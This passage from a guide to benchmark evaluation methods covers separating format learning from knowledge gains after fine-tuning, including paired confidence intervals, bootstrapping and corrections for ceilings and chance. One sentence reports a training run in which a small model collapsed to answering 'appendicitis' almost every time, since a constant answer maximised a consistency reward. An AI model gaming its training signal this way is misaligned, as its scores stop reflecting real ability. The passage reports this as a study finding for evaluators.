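Bunn and colleagues varied the subject of the practice questions. OLMo-1B scored 58.3% on the easier ARC questions after practice on science questions, and 35.3% after practice on questions about everyday situations. This 23-point difference mixes the effect of learning science with the effect of learning the format, because the two copies of the model hadn't learned the format equally well. On an artificial task that tests only whether a model can give the letter of the right option, the copy trained on science scored 100% and the other scored 67%. Accuracy also kept rising as the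 researchers added more practice questions, up to 50,000, so there is no obvious point at which the model has learned only the format.

Wang and Heckel's method gives the model almost no new information about the subject, since it supplies only one correct answer. They also tested for memorisation by training on half of the MATH-500 problems and testing on the other half, and found nearly the same accuracy on both. However, the method is itself RL on mathematics, and training on one problem was enough to double Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500. If the method closes the gap between the starting model and the fine-tuned one, the starting model could reach a similar level with very little help, but the fine-tuned model may still have learned more than the format.

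A more direct answer is to limit what practice can change and to measure the content separately. Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, freeze the model and train only a soft prompt, the same device that ProMoT uses to absorb the answer format. In Erkan's summary of the results, the soft prompt consists of ten short lists of numbers, which the researchers train for 80 steps. During this training, they track two scores:

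- **Format:** how often the response has the required form, whether or not it is correct.
- **Knowledge:** how often the model prefers the right option or, on open questions, how often the right answer appears anywhere in the response.

The format score rose to between 90% and 100%, while the knowledge score stayed flat. This is good evidence that such light training taught the models little except the format. On open questions, the knowledge score also counts a response as correct if it contains the right answer among wrong ones. This should not hide a real improvement unless the starting model had often mentioned the right answer by luck.

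An evaluator can apply the same idea to any kind of fine-tuning by training the model briefly on a different subject from the test and tracking, throughout training, a score that doesn't depend on the answer format. If that score rises, the model has learned more than the format.

The choice of training data also matters. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Their own method uses one solved problem, and changing that problem made a difference of less than a point. But the method can still fail. When training skipped the solved problem, a small model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time on a medical test, because a model that always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent. The method is also poorly suited to code, since two correct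 programs rarely look the same.

All of these studies gave models practice in the format of the benchmark where one group of models already led. If a gain seems to be missing in a new format, the evaluator should instead give both models practice in that new format and check whether the fine-tuned model moves ahead.

### Testing the difference between two gains

Suppose an evaluator tests a starting model and its fine-tuned version on the same 500 questions in two formats. Accuracy rises by 12 points in the trained format and by 2 points in the other. Many questions have the same result before and after training, and only the others affect the gain.

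| Format | Wrong before, right after | Right before, wrong after | Gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 80 | 20 | 12 points | 8.2 to 15.8 |
| Other | 30 | 20 | 2 points | −0.8 to 4.8 |

The interval extends on either side of the gain by:

margin = 1.96 × √((share of questions that changed − gain²) ÷ number of questions)

In the other format, the result changed on 50 of the 500 questions, or 10%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √((0.10 − 0.02²) ÷ 500) = 0.028, or 2.8 points. If the two models had answered different sets of 500 questions and each got about half of them right, the margin would have been about 6.2 points. The smaller margin is the main statistical reason for giving both models the same questions.

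The interval around the 2-point gain includes zero, but it also includes a gain of 4 points, which is a third of the gain in the trained format. The evaluator would need about 960 questions to exclude zero, assuming the same 2-point gain and the same share of changed questions.

An interval that excludes zero in one format but not in the other isn't, by itself, good evidence that the gain depends on format. If the gains had been 4 and 2 points, with 10% of the questions changing in each format, the intervals would be about 1.3 to 6.7 and −0.8 to 4.8. Only the first excludes zero, but the gains differ by just 2 points, with a margin of about 3.9, so the interval for the difference includes zero.

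The evaluator should therefore test the difference between the gains directly. In the original example, the difference is 12 − 2 = 10 points. If changes in one format are unrelated to changes in the other, the margins combine as √(3.8² + 2.8²) = 4.7, so the interval runs from 5.3 to 14.7 points. The gain is clearly larger in the trained format, although the evaluator still can't say whether the other format improved at all. If the same questions tend to improve in both formats, the interval will be narrower.

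A bootstrap gives this interval without any assumption about how the changes are related, and it also works for AUC:

1. Draw 500 questions at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and keep all four results for each question together (two models in two formats).
2. Calculate both gains and the difference between them.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

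If the test has several wordings of each question, the evaluator should sample by question and keep all wordings of a question together, because answers to them aren't independent.

These intervals account only for the choice of questions. A model that samples its responses also scores differently from run to run. Hochlehnert and colleagues found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between repeated runs, with the largest variation on tests of 30 or 40 problems. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. On the 30-problem AIME 2024 exam, the gains of several small RL-trained models were within the chance variation in their starting model's score. Results also vary between training runs, so a claim about a training method, rather than one trained model, needs several training runs.

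### Ceilings, chance levels and different scales

Even a precise difference between gains can mislead if a model has more room to improve in one format than in another. A model that starts at 92% in one format can gain at most 8 points. If it rises to 96%, it has eliminated half of its errors. A rise from 40% to 52% in another format is three times as large in points but eliminates only a fifth of the errors. The evaluator should report both models' scores as well as the gains, and use harder questions if a score is close to 100%.

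Guessing shrinks gains in formats with few options. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, the share it knows is:

known share = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

If a model guesses at random among four options when it doesn't know the answer, a rise in accuracy from 55% to 64% means that the share of questions it can answer without guessing rose from 40% to 52%. That 9-point gain is equivalent to a 12-point gain in free text, where the chance of guessing correctly is close to zero. This correction for guessing is rough because models also rule out some options and favour certain letters. It's most useful as a check. If it changes which format has the larger gain, the evidence that the gain depends on format is weak.

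When two formats have different measures, such as accuracy and AUC, the evaluator can train another copy directly in the test format and use its gain as the yardstick:

share carried over = gain in the test format after training in another format ÷ gain in the test format after training in that format

In the invented transfer table near the start, free-text training raised accuracy on letter answers by 6 points and letter training raised it by 8, so free-text training produced 75% of the gain that letter training did. Both gains come from the same column, so the units cancel. This share becomes unreliable when the gain from letter training is small, and it exceeds 100% when free-text training produces the larger gain.

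### What to report

- Both models' scores in every format tested, with the exact prompts, the chance level and the number of questions.
- The settings, response limit and number of attempts for each model, and how the evaluator chose them.
- The share of responses in each format that were unreadable, cut off or refusals.
- The gain according to each extractor, with the stored responses so that others can score them again.
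- The result of a control trained on the format alone, and how often its answers were readable.
- Scores before and after equal practice, with the subject and amount of practice.
- The difference between the gains, with its confidence interval and the number of training runs.
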